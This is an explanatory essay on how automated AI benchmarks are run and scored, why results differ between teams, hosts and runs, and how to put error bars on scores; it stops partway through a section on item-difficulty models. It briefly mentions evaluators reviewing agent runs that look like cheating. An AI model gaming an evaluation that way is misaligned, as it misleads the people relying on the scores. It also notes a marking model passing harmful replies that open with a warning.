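# Reproducibility and Validity of Automated AI Benchmarks, and What They Contribute to Assurance

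## What an automated benchmark is, and what assurance asks for

An automated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for an AI model and a rule that lets a computer mark the results without a person judging each answer. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, researchers use them to follow progress from year to year, and companies and governments read them when deciding which systems to buy or restrict. Assurance means giving people justified confidence, based on evidence that others can examine, that a system meets the claims someone makes for it in a particular use. It is a wider activity than benchmarking and an older one, which engineers applied to nuclear plants long before language models existed.

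A benchmark score can be part of that evidence. Its value depends on whether another team can reproduce the score and whether the test measures what its name suggests.

### One score from start to finish

GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each has four options, so blind guessing earns about 25%. The questions come from GPQA, a set of 448 that specialists wrote to be unanswerable with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the benchmark, reports that skilled non-experts scored 34% on the full set, despite spending over half an hour on average with free use of the web, while people who held or were working towards a doctorate in the field scored 65%. A question entered the Diamond subset only if two independent experts had answered it correctly and most non-experts had got it wrong.

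Each question is an *item*. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a public version of the test that runs on the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation software, includes a typical one. Two quantum states last for 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the model must pick the energy difference that would let a physicist tell them apart. (The shorter a state's life, the more its energy blurs. Here the blur is roughly 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and only one option, 10⁻⁴, exceeds it.)

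The item reaches the model inside a *prompt*, the full text the model receives, which contains the question, the four options, and an instruction to reply with the word ANSWER, a colon and a letter. The evaluator has no copy of most commercial models, so a program sends the prompt over the internet to a company that hosts the model, along with settings such as *temperature*, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. The *scorer*, here a few lines of code, finds the letter in the model's reply and compares it with the answer key. Other benchmarks use a suite of software tests as the scorer, or a second language model that checks the answer against a marking guide. The final step is to average the scores, which for GPQA-Diamond means dividing the number of right answers by the number of items. In a run from December 2025, Inspect Evals recorded 71.7% for Anthropic's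 Claude Sonnet 4.5, or 142 of 198 questions.

Even the most routine of these parts can change the result. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks and publishes the scores, gives no points for a reply in the wrong format. Under that rule, the small model Mistral-7B-Instruct averaged 15% on GPQA-Diamond, well below what random guessing would get, because it wrote answers in a format the scorer could not read.

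GPQA-Diamond is no longer useful for ranking the best models. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out. By September 2026 the top entry in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* table stood at 95.45%, and the company, which tests models commercially, had stopped running the benchmark on new ones. The benchmark is *saturated*, meaning that scores are too close to the ceiling to separate one strong model from another. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) treats it as representative of a whole generation of saturated tests. It is still a good example of an automated benchmark because there is so little between a model's answer and its score.

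### When the model has to act

SWE-bench Verified is more complex. Its 500 items are real problems, nearly all of them bugs, from 12 open-source software projects written in Python. In each case, a user reported the problem on the code-sharing site GitHub and the project's maintainers later fixed it. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. It does not see the tests used to grade the patch.

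The scorer runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they show whether the patch fixes the bug. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the human fix, so they detect a patch that breaks something else. The item counts as solved only if both groups pass.

The "Verified" in SWE-bench Verified means that software developers screened the items for flaws. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers reviewed 1,699 items from the original SWE-bench, with three developers reviewing each item, looking for vague problem reports and for tests that would reject a correct solution. They discarded 68.3% of the items, and OpenAI selected 500 from the rest. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) estimates that about 90% of the 500 would take an experienced engineer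 less than an hour.

A model on its own only produces text, so it needs software called a *scaffold* (many writers say *harness*) to open files and run commands. The scaffold supplies tools, prompts and memory, and a loop in which the model takes an action, receives the result and takes another. The evaluator also sets a *budget*, which limits the tokens, attempts, time or money the system may use on an item. A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of one.

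Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes one such arrangement in full. The prompt contains the bug report, the remaining budget and a warning not to alter the tests. The scaffold is a simple loop with a command line and two file-editing tools. The budget is 2 million tokens of new text, plus 20 million that the system re-reads from a cache. The system works in a sealed Linux environment without network access, and Epoch AI deletes the part of each project's history that postdates the bug report because it contains the human solution. Sixteen items would not run reliably on Epoch AI's machines, so the final score is a percentage of the remaining 484.

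Everything in the previous paragraph belongs to the *protocol*: the items, prompts, settings, scaffold, budget, scorer and averaging rule that together fix how a benchmark is run. People quote "a SWE-bench score" as though the benchmark's name were enough to explain it, but the score depends on both the model and the protocol. Human checking improves a set of items without making it perfect. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and has estimated that 5% to 10% of its items contain errors.

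Another common measure is the *time horizon*, reported by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the hours measure a task's difficulty rather than how long the AI works, since the AI often finishes several times faster than a person. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to many pass-or-fail results. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using. Six months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

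### Who runs the tests, and why machines do the marking

Developers test their own models both for launch announcements and to assess risk. OpenAI adopted SWE-bench as one of several tests under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking severe risks, so a score could affect how dangerous the company judged a model to be. Outside organizations such as METR and Epoch AI also test models. Epoch AI is funded mainly by philanthropic grants and donations, and it lets readers open the logs of many of its runs to see each question and how it was scored.

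Governments have their own evaluators, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. NIST has also analysed the scores of 22 models on GPQA-Diamond and two other benchmarks. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, along with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. The Network was founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CAISI and the Network have each written guidance on automated testing in 2026.

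The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* attributes the spread of automated benchmarks to scale and consistency, since evaluators can collect a great many results and apply similar tests to different models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* adds that such tests suit organisations short of time, expertise or money, but cannot meet every purpose. They can save a lot of time. In the December 2025 run, GPT-5.1 completed all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions in two minutes and six seconds.

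The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that once evaluators decide to automate, they drift towards abilities that a machine can mark, and may end up testing a convenient stand-in for the ability they cared about. Automated evaluations also still need human work. A single METR evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, six for each task. In theory the runs take a day, but the evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and several people review any run that looks like cheating.

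### What assurance adds to a score

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, the international standard for assurance in systems and software, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. NCC Group (2026), a security consultancy, quotes this definition with a note that assurance is always about a claim. A benchmark percentage on its own is not a claim about anything a buyer or regulator has to decide. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly distinguishes an evaluation, which is one particular test, from an assessment, which is a broader judgment about whether the evidence supports a claim and may draw on documents and interviews as well as scores.

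An *assurance case* sets out that judgment in writing. ISO/IEC lists its contents as a top-level claim about the system, a structured argument for the claim, the evidence, and the assumptions behind the argument. The standard covers the structure of the case but not the quality of its contents, so a complete assurance case can still be a bad one, and someone has to read it and judge. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* includes developers, firms that deploy AI and outside specialists among those who can provide assurance, and gives the outside specialists a particular role in independent checking.

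Suppose a clothing retailer is considering an AI agent that would read customers' messages, look up their orders, and pay or refuse refunds. The vendor advertises a score of 74% on a customer-service benchmark. The manager who must approve the agent needs support for a more specific claim, such as that, working with the retailer's own order system and returns policy, it pays valid refunds under £100, refuses invalid ones, passes doubtful cases to staff, and pays out wrongly in fewer than 1 in 200 cases.

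A score of 74% leaves that claim almost entirely open, because it doesn't show what the agent did in the other 26% of cases. The retailer might be satisfied if the agent handed them to a human colleague, but would be losing money if it paid people who had no right to it. In a comment on NIST's draft guidance, Princeton University researchers argued that accuracy is a necessary but insufficient objective for an evaluation. Besides approving or rejecting the agent, the manager could cap the amounts or have staff approve each payment for the first three months, and each option calls for a different strength of evidence.

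Before relying on the 74%, she would want to check it in several separate ways. A result is *repeatable* if the same team gets it again with the same setup. It is *reproducible* if a different team gets it from the same materials and protocol. A finding is *replicated* if it holds with a new implementation or newly collected items. *Construct validity* concerns whether a benchmark measures the ability or property it claims to measure, and *external validity* concerns whether a test result holds under the conditions of real use.

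Evaluators do sometimes reproduce results in this sense. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.4% on GPQA-Diamond, and Epoch AI got 84.8% when it ran the test, with a margin of error that covers the difference. This is good evidence that Google reported the score honestly and that the procedure was sound, but it is not evidence about whether the model would be useful in a laboratory.

In the refund case, suppose the benchmark behind the 74% contains 100 simulated customers, all entitled to a refund, and the scorer checks only whether the money went out. An agent that pays anyone who asks will do well on it, and will score 74% if it pulls up the wrong order 26 times. The vendor runs the test again and gets 74%. An outside laboratory downloads the items and the code and also gets 74%. A third group writes 100 new customers to the same pattern and gets 73%. The result is repeatable,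 reproducible and replicated, but nobody has tested whether the agent refuses customers who aren't entitled to a refund.

Adding customers with no right to a refund would fix the test's construct validity. External validity would still be in doubt, because simulated customers tend to state their order number and wait politely, while real ones lose or forge receipts, or tell their friends that the new assistant gives in if pressed. The manager would also face the first problem again if the vendor kept the improved test's items and protocol secret, because she would have a relevant score but would have to take the vendor's word for it.

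## Why the same test gives different results

In the refund example, the vendor, the outside laboratory and the third group all got roughly the same score, but real evaluators often get different ones. If the vendor gets 74% and the laboratory gets 66%, the manager has to know what the two teams kept the same before she can tell whether either made a mistake.

| Grade | Who runs the test | What has to stay fixed | What success shows |
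|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | The same team | Everything: model version, items, protocol, machines | The score was not a fluke of one run |
| Reproducible | A different team | The model, the items and the protocol as the first team wrote it down | The score does not rest on choices that the first team never recorded |
| Replicated | Usually a different team | Only the claim under test | The finding is not peculiar to one set of items or one piece of code |

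Other fields use these words differently. Until 2020 the Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists, called a result "replicated" when a second team got it with the first team's materials and "reproduced" when that team used its own, but it then swapped the two terms. In physical measurement, a reproducible result may come from a different instrument in another building.

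### Why a model varies at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the software running a language model always picks the most likely next token, so the same prompt should produce the same reply every time. In practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an explanation that starts with how computers add numbers.

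A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition. Suppose it keeps three digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it adds 1230 and 4 first, it gets 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8 and then 1238, which rounds to 1240. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the total. The company's researchers took eight numbers whose true total is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

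The operations that generate text on a graphics chip add their numbers in a fixed order for a given workload. Multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on such a chip gives exactly the same result each time. Thinking Machines Lab therefore found that the variation does not come from the chip splitting work among many cores that may finish in an unpredictable order, which many engineers had blamed.

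A server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the software divides up the additions differently for large and small batches. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, so the software can do the additions for the same prompt in a different order at busy and quiet times. This can change the rounding slightly, and when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, that tiny difference decides which one ranks first.

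The researchers asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Because each token depends on the ones before it, the replies diverged further from there.

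They fixed this by rewriting the low-level programs that do the arithmetic so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 replies were then identical. The fix made the system slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the better version of the fix. An evaluator who runs an open model on her own hardware can accept that delay, but one who sends prompts to a commercial service can't control how the company does the arithmetic.

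Much of this drift is harmless in a multiple-choice test, because two differently worded replies can end on the same letter. It affects agents more, because a slightly different command can return a different result, which the next step then builds on. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that scores had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 percentage points even at temperature zero.

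Identical replies are most useful for finding bugs. The match holds only for one combination of chip and software version, so a second laboratory may get a different reply that is just as repeatable. A thousand copies of one reply also contain no more information about the model than a single copy. A benchmark only needs its average score to stay within a stated range when the team runs the test again.

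### The same questions, set up by different people

Even for a very simple benchmark like GPQA-Diamond, Epoch AI found four widely available implementations that differ. The one by the research group EleutherAI uses a temperature of 0.0 for models accessed over the internet. OpenAI has published two, with defaults of 0.5 and 1.0, and the chip company Groq has one with a default of 0.5. Only EleutherAI's version and one of OpenAI's include an instruction to think step by step. The requested answer formats also differ, and some prompts include a line saying that the model is a helpful assistant.

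For current models on GPQA-Diamond, the choice of prompt and temperature seems to matter little. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with various prompts and temperatures and got averages between 74% and 80%. With only 198 questions, that spread could be due to chance. Developers' published scores also match those of independent testers. Earlier models could be more sensitive to wording. The scaffold, discussed two sections below, matters far more when a model has to act.

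Much larger differences came from the choice of company hosting the model. Anyone can run an open model, and many firms rent out access to the same one. Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond through a range of these firms, averaging four runs for each and keeping everything else the same. Scores differed between hosts for every model tested.

Some hosts refused requests that arrived too quickly, and after three retries the evaluators counted each refusal as a wrong answer. Others sent back empty replies, or stopped a reply before it reached its limit. Several allowed fewer tokens than they advertised, which cuts off a model while it is still working towards an answer. The evaluators dropped hosts whose stated limit was too low, since the larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for some of these questions. Amazon's service, when reached through the intermediary OpenRouter,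 did not receive the setting for how much reasoning the model should do, so gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high effort, as if extra reasoning made no difference.

Scoring refusals as failures exaggerates the effect, and Epoch AI did so deliberately to measure how much trouble hosts cause. For its public results, it normally reruns failed questions until the errors are gone. But an evaluator who doesn't read the logs may never notice the errors. Hosts also did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with the established Qwen3. This is a problem because people most want independent scores in the weeks after a release.

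The interface between the evaluator's program and the model can also shift a score. Many companies accept requests in a common format that OpenAI introduced, but that format may leave out features of their own interfaces. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the common one on tau-bench, a simulated customer-service test. Both companies have a reason to prefer their own interfaces, but a 23-point gap would be enough to make a strong model look mediocre to the refund manager.

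The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to guard against such faults by checking that early results roughly agree with the developer's published scores, and by investigating any large gap. This catches broken setups, but it also makes later agreement weaker evidence that the developer's score is right. A team that stops repairing its setup once its score matches the developer's will tend to agree with the developer even when the developer's score is too high. It is safer to repair any fault found in the logs, whether it raises or lowers the score.

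### Models that change or disappear

A company that hosts a model can alter the model without renaming it. It may store the model's parameters with fewer digits to save memory (quantisation), or switch to new software that has a bug. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that such changes are hard to detect from average scores. If a team gets 74% on a test in March and 71% in June, the cause may be chance, a change in the service, or a different model.

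Companies also withdraw models. In March 2023 OpenAI gave a few days' notice that it would close access to Codex, a code-writing model that many academic papers had tested. Researchers objected, and OpenAI kept access open for them through a special programme. Without such an arrangement, nobody outside the company can reproduce a score for a retired closed model. Open models don't have this problem, since anyone can keep a copy.

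The Network recommends keeping a record of the full inputs and outputs, the model version, the host, every setting and the exact version of the test code. With this record, an outsider can still check the marking and arithmetic years later, but can't tell whether the model would have given the same answers again.

### The computer an agent works on

An agent needs a computer to work on, and setting up hundreds of them reliably is hard. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified items when it tested its models o3 and o4-mini, which Epoch AI attributes to infrastructure problems. Leaving out 23 items makes the result less certain. If a model solved 334 of the 477, or 70%, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how it would have done on the missing ones. Epoch AI's own figure for the benchmark covers 484 items, so the two organisations ran slightly different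 tests.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) began when the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line, did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because the computing environment crashed. Each task runs in a *container*, a sealed-off environment with its own share of memory and processing power, and the benchmark includes a recommended size for that share. Anthropic's system shut a container down as soon as it exceeded the recommendation, while the leaderboard's host let containers exceed it temporarily.

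Anthropic then ran one Claude model, with the same scaffold and tasks, under six limits ranging from the exact recommendation to no limit. Crashes and similar faults fell from 5.8% at the strictest limit to 2.1% at three times the recommendation, and to 0.5% with no limit. Up to three times the recommendation, the success rate barely changed, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that, the success rate rose faster than the crash rate fell, and with no limit the success rate was 6 points higher than at the strictest limit.

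By that stage the extra memory was changing which approaches could work, as well as preventing accidental crashes. One task asks the agent to fit a particular kind of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python packages for data analysis, which uses up the memory under a tight limit before they begin the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed. The first approach also works under a generous limit, so the amount of memory can affect which of two AI models looks better.

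The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. With five times the baseline memory, scores on 227 problems rose by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the setups are documented and match. Its engineers have also noticed scores changing with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly at busy times, but they have not measured this.

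Simpler faults can do more damage to the result on a single task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a hacking task that two models each failed in all ten of their attempts. The agent had to download a file that opened normally in a web browser, but its virtual computer could not look up the address. A keyword search for signs of trouble with the environment flagged 13% of one model's failures on that benchmark and 40% of the other's. Some of the flagged tasks could still have been solved another way, so the environment does not explain every failure, but it probably made both models look weaker than they were.

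### When governments ran the same tests

In late 2024 the AI institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore showed how these differences arise when all three tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on the same public benchmarks. They reported the results in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Two of them used the same eight examples. The American team measured 96.4%, the British team 94.8% and the Singaporean team 89.9%. The teams swapped code and logs, read the model's replies together, and traced the gap to how their programs picked the final answer out of a reply and how long a reply they allowed. Correcting these raised the Singaporean team's score to 96.2%.

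Singapore's figure drew attention because the other two were higher. If all three teams had cut off the model's replies at the same point, they could have agreed on a score near 90%, and nobody would have looked for a fault.

On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text doesn't answer, the British team got a score of 73.3, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the American team 82.7. The score combines how many of the model's answers were right with how many of the right answers it found. No bug caused the differences. The American team had spent time improving its instructions and asked the model to reason before answering, while the other two gave basic instructions. The teams disagreed about how much help a model should get, and sharing code would have revealed that disagreement without settling it. The members chose to report the range of scores across different ways of prompting,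 which seems the honest answer.

Agreeing on prompts beforehand is quicker than reconciling results afterwards. Members did this for the cybersecurity part of their second exercise, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that it saved time. The rest of that exercise tested the safeguards of two open models in ten languages. Singapore ran all the tests, and members marked the replies in languages their staff knew. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems, but this part still tells us less than the first exercise about whether independent teams get the same scores.

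A test could use the same items and get the same replies, yet produce a different score with a different marker. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's verdicts with those of human markers on the same replies. They disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese replies, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 6.7% of the Korean ones. Most often, a reply opened with a warning but went on to give harmful information, and the model accepted it because of the warning. Human verdicts are not a perfectly stable reference either, as some markers changed their minds when they returned to a prompt they had already judged.

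A third exercise in 2025 moved on to agents. For its cybersecurity part, British, European and Australian evaluators started from a common protocol and varied one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. Raising the temperature reduced one model's success rate and left the other's mostly unaffected. Seah and colleagues name Model E as the sensitive one in their statistical analysis but Model F in their key findings. Their detailed figures support Model E.

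Those figures also suggest why the two models reacted differently. The evaluators ran Model F with extra settings that stopped it from choosing unlikely tokens, while Model E could choose any token. Although the protocol listed a temperature of 1.15 for both models, their sampling was therefore not equally random.

### New items

A model that gets the same score each time on the same items may not do as well on others of the same kind. The classic attempt to test this involved ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs for testing image recognition. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network easily beat the other programs on it, a result that Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) credits with starting the deep-learning revolution. Researchers then spent years improving their models against the same test photographs, so it was reasonable to suspect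 that the models had become good at those photographs in particular.

In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as possible, and ran existing models on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking largely held, and the gaps between them were usually at least as large as on the old test set. The researchers concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and that years of reusing the old ones had done little to distort comparisons between models.

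Results like this are important to the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who published a book on benchmarks in 2026. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and thinks they are badly broken but can be repaired. In his account, they have mainly been able to establish which model is better. A model's percentage score depends on accidents in how the test items were collected, but models often keep the same ranking on newly collected items, which helps explain how a flawed method could guide the field for so long.

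Language models show some sign of the same pattern. In the third joint exercise, members translated 156 tasks about fraud and leaks of private information from English into eight other languages, which is a rough way of making new items. The larger model behaved safely in about 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in about 14% to 35%. The larger model scored higher in every language. But this was an easy test, because the averages, 46% and 23%, were so far apart. Leading models are often separated by a few points, and a modest change in the items could change their order.

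The argument is weaker for language models in two other ways. First, image models in the ImageNet era learned from a known set of photographs that did not include the test set, while language models learn from much of the public internet, which may well include the items of a popular benchmark. A model can therefore lead because it was trained on more of the answers. Second, an image model receives a picture and returns a label, whereas an agent's score also depends on its scaffold, host and memory limit. These can help one model more than another, so a ranking found under one protocol may not hold under another.

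A dependable ranking could help the refund manager choose between two vendors, but it would not be enough to support her claim that fewer than 1 payment in 200 is wrong. An agent could stay in first place on a new set of customers while its rate of wrong payments rose from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20.

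## How much of a score is chance

In the refund example, the gap between the vendor's 74% and the laboratory's 66% could be luck, even if both teams ran the test the same way. A score depends partly on which 100 customers whoever wrote the benchmark happened to invent, and another 100 might have suited the agent better or worse. The agent's behavior also varies from run to run, even with the same customer.

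### The error bar on one score

Suppose a model would get a proportion p of all possible items of some kind right, and a benchmark contains n of them, picked at random and each answered once. Every item is then like the toss of a coin that lands heads with probability p. A single toss has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of p(1 − p). Averaging n separate tosses divides the variance by n, and taking the square root gives an error in the same units as the score:

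standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of the time, the measured score will be within 1.96 standard errors of p. For a model that scores 77% on the 198 items of GPQA-Diamond, p(1 − p) is 0.177. Dividing by 198 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.030, or 3.0 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends 5.9 points either side of the score, from about 71% to 83%. Halving the width of that interval would require four times as many items.

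The averages of 74% to 80% that Epoch AI got for gpt-oss under different prompts and temperatures all fall inside this range. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch AI used the same 198 questions each time, so the choice of questions cannot explain the spread. The only remaining source of chance is the model's own inconsistency. That seems large enough to explain the spread, because Epoch AI saw about as much variation when it used a single implementation.

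The formula fails on small benchmarks. If an agent handles all 20 test cases correctly, p is 1 and the standard error is zero, even though the agent could still fail on other cases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that methods of this type perform very poorly on small, specialised benchmarks and usually give error bars that are much too small.

The refund manager can use a more direct calculation for her claim that the agent pays out wrongly in fewer than 1 in 200 cases. An agent that errs in exactly 1 in 200 cases has a 0.995ⁿ chance of handling n customers without a mistake, which first drops below 5% at 598 customers. She would need about 600 test customers without a wrong payment to support her claim at the usual 95% confidence level. At that level, 100 customers without a wrong payment are still compatible with an error rate of nearly 3%.

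### Comparing two models

When two models answer separate sets of items, the variance of the gap between their scores is the sum of the two scores' variances. For two models near 77%, each tested on its own 198 items, the standard error of the gap is √(3.0² + 3.0²), or 4.2 points. The measured gap has to reach about 8 points to be distinguishable from chance. If the true gap were 8 points, the test would miss it about half the time, since the measured gap is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. The true gap would need to be about 12 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

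Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out this arithmetic for people who test language models. The statistics were old, but evaluators rarely used them. Meta's technical report on Llama 3 was an exception, though Miller thought some of its confidence intervals were too narrow and others too wide.

One of Miller's recommendations costs nothing when both models have answered the same items, which is to compare them item by item. Suppose models A and B both take GPQA-Diamond, with these results:

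| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 132 | 20 |
| A wrong | 8 | 38 |

Model A answers 152 of 198 items correctly (76.8%) and model B answers 140 (70.7%), a gap of 6.1 points. Both models were right or both were wrong on 170 items, so the evidence about which is better comes from the other 28, which A won by 20 to 8. An interval based on the item-by-item differences extends 5.2 points either side of the gap, which excludes zero. If the evaluator ignores the pairing, the interval extends 8.6 points either side, and the gap could easily be chance. With separate samples, each model would have to answer about 550 items to match the precision of the paired comparison.

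Pairing helps because models tend to get the same items wrong, and it helps less when that tendency is weaker. It requires each model's result on each item, which an outsider can't recover from two published percentages.

Miller also gives a formula for how many items a comparison needs. Under assumptions he considers reasonable, detecting a true gap of 3 points 80% of the time takes about 969 independent items, even when the two models' scores are paired by item and don't vary between runs. If each model answers each item once and its scores vary between runs as much as in another of his examples, the number rises to nearly 3,900. Many benchmarks are far smaller than that.

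The model at the top of a leaderboard is likely to have been lucky as well as good. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen et al., 2026) estimated the size of this effect on SWE-bench Verified by repeatedly drawing random samples of its tasks and re-ranking the entries on each sample. Two entries shared the top score of 79.2%, which the paper estimated was inflated by 0.9 percentage points through luck. The top score on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Of the 173 entries, 13 were in a leading group whose order could not be determined from the data.

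### What running the test again can fix

The variance of a score has one part from the choice of items and another from the model's inconsistency. If the model answers each item R times and the evaluator averages the results, the total is

variance = (variance between items + variance between runs/R)/n

Raising R reduces only the part due to inconsistency. In Miller's example with 198 items, going from one answer per item to ten lowers the smallest gap a paired test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5, and unlimited answers would lower it only to about 6.6.

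That example assumes that items are spread evenly from impossible to certain, but results on real benchmarks may vary less between runs. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model got the same result all five times on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would therefore have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most erratic one. The runs used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, and repetition would probably help more at a higher one.

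Agents seem to be less consistent. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3-32B ten times on SWE-bench Verified with the same scaffold and settings, its scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. The standard deviation between runs was 1.4 points, while the formula for a single run gives a total standard error of 1.9 points. Run-to-run variation therefore accounted for roughly half of the variance, compared with about a quarter for the median model in the programming study. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, for agents of typical variability, an evaluator needs about nine runs of each agent to detect a 2-point improvement on these 500 tasks, and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

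Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to avoid repeated runs, as some evaluators do. On a set of true-or-false questions where the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a single run at the normal temperature has a variance of 1/4 per question, and repetition can remove two-thirds of it. At temperature zero, the model always gives its most likely answer, so its answer to each question is either always right or always wrong. The variance is still 1/4, but repetition cannot reduce it.

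Repeated runs make more sense when new problems are expensive. Zhou and colleagues estimate that five runs per problem would be the best use of a budget if writing and checking a new problem cost about 88 times as much as generating one answer. They recommend starting with two or three runs to measure how inconsistent a model is, then spending the rest of the budget on more problems.

### Accuracy on the benchmark and beyond it

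Whether to count chance in the choice of questions depends on what the evaluator wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, meaning performance on the questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, meaning performance across the wider population of similar questions.

If a model gives the same answer to a question every time and scores 77% on GPQA-Diamond, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 77%, because every run would produce the same score. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain by 5.9 points either way, because another 198 questions of the same kind might have been easier or harder for it. A laboratory checking whether a vendor reported its score honestly needs the interval for benchmark accuracy, while a buyer who wants to know how the model will do on new questions needs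 the wider interval for generalized accuracy.

Mixing up the two can make an interval too narrow or too wide. In the programming study, an evaluator might treat five answers to each of 99 problems as 495 separate results and calculate a single interval from them. Zhou and colleagues found that this interval was about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the same 99. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In each pair, one model was better on those questions, but the data didn't show that it would be better on others.

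### Modelling the difficulty of each item

Averaging the answers treats every item alike. NIST also tried a *generalized linear mixed model* (GLMM), a method that is common in other fields but not among people who test AI, and which estimates how hard each item is. In its simplest form, it gives every language model an ability and every item a difficulty, and combines them like this:

log(q/(1 − q)) = ability − difficulty

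Here q is the chance that the language model gets the item right on any one trial. The left-hand side, the logarithm of the odds, can take any value, so q stays between 0 and 100% whatever the ability and difficulty. A language model with an ability of 1.2 has a 77% chance on an item of average difficulty (0), a 31% chance on a hard item (2) and a 96% chance on an easy one (−2). Each trial is then a random draw with probability q of success, which accounts for the variation between runs.

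Software estimates the abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit the table of right and wrong answers, assuming that the difficulties follow a bell curve whose width it also estimates. Generalized accuracy is the average of q over that whole curve, including difficulties that no item in the benchmark has. If the curve has a standard deviation of 2, the language model above averages about 68%. This is lower than its 77% on an item of average difficulty because it loses more on hard items than it gains on easy ones.

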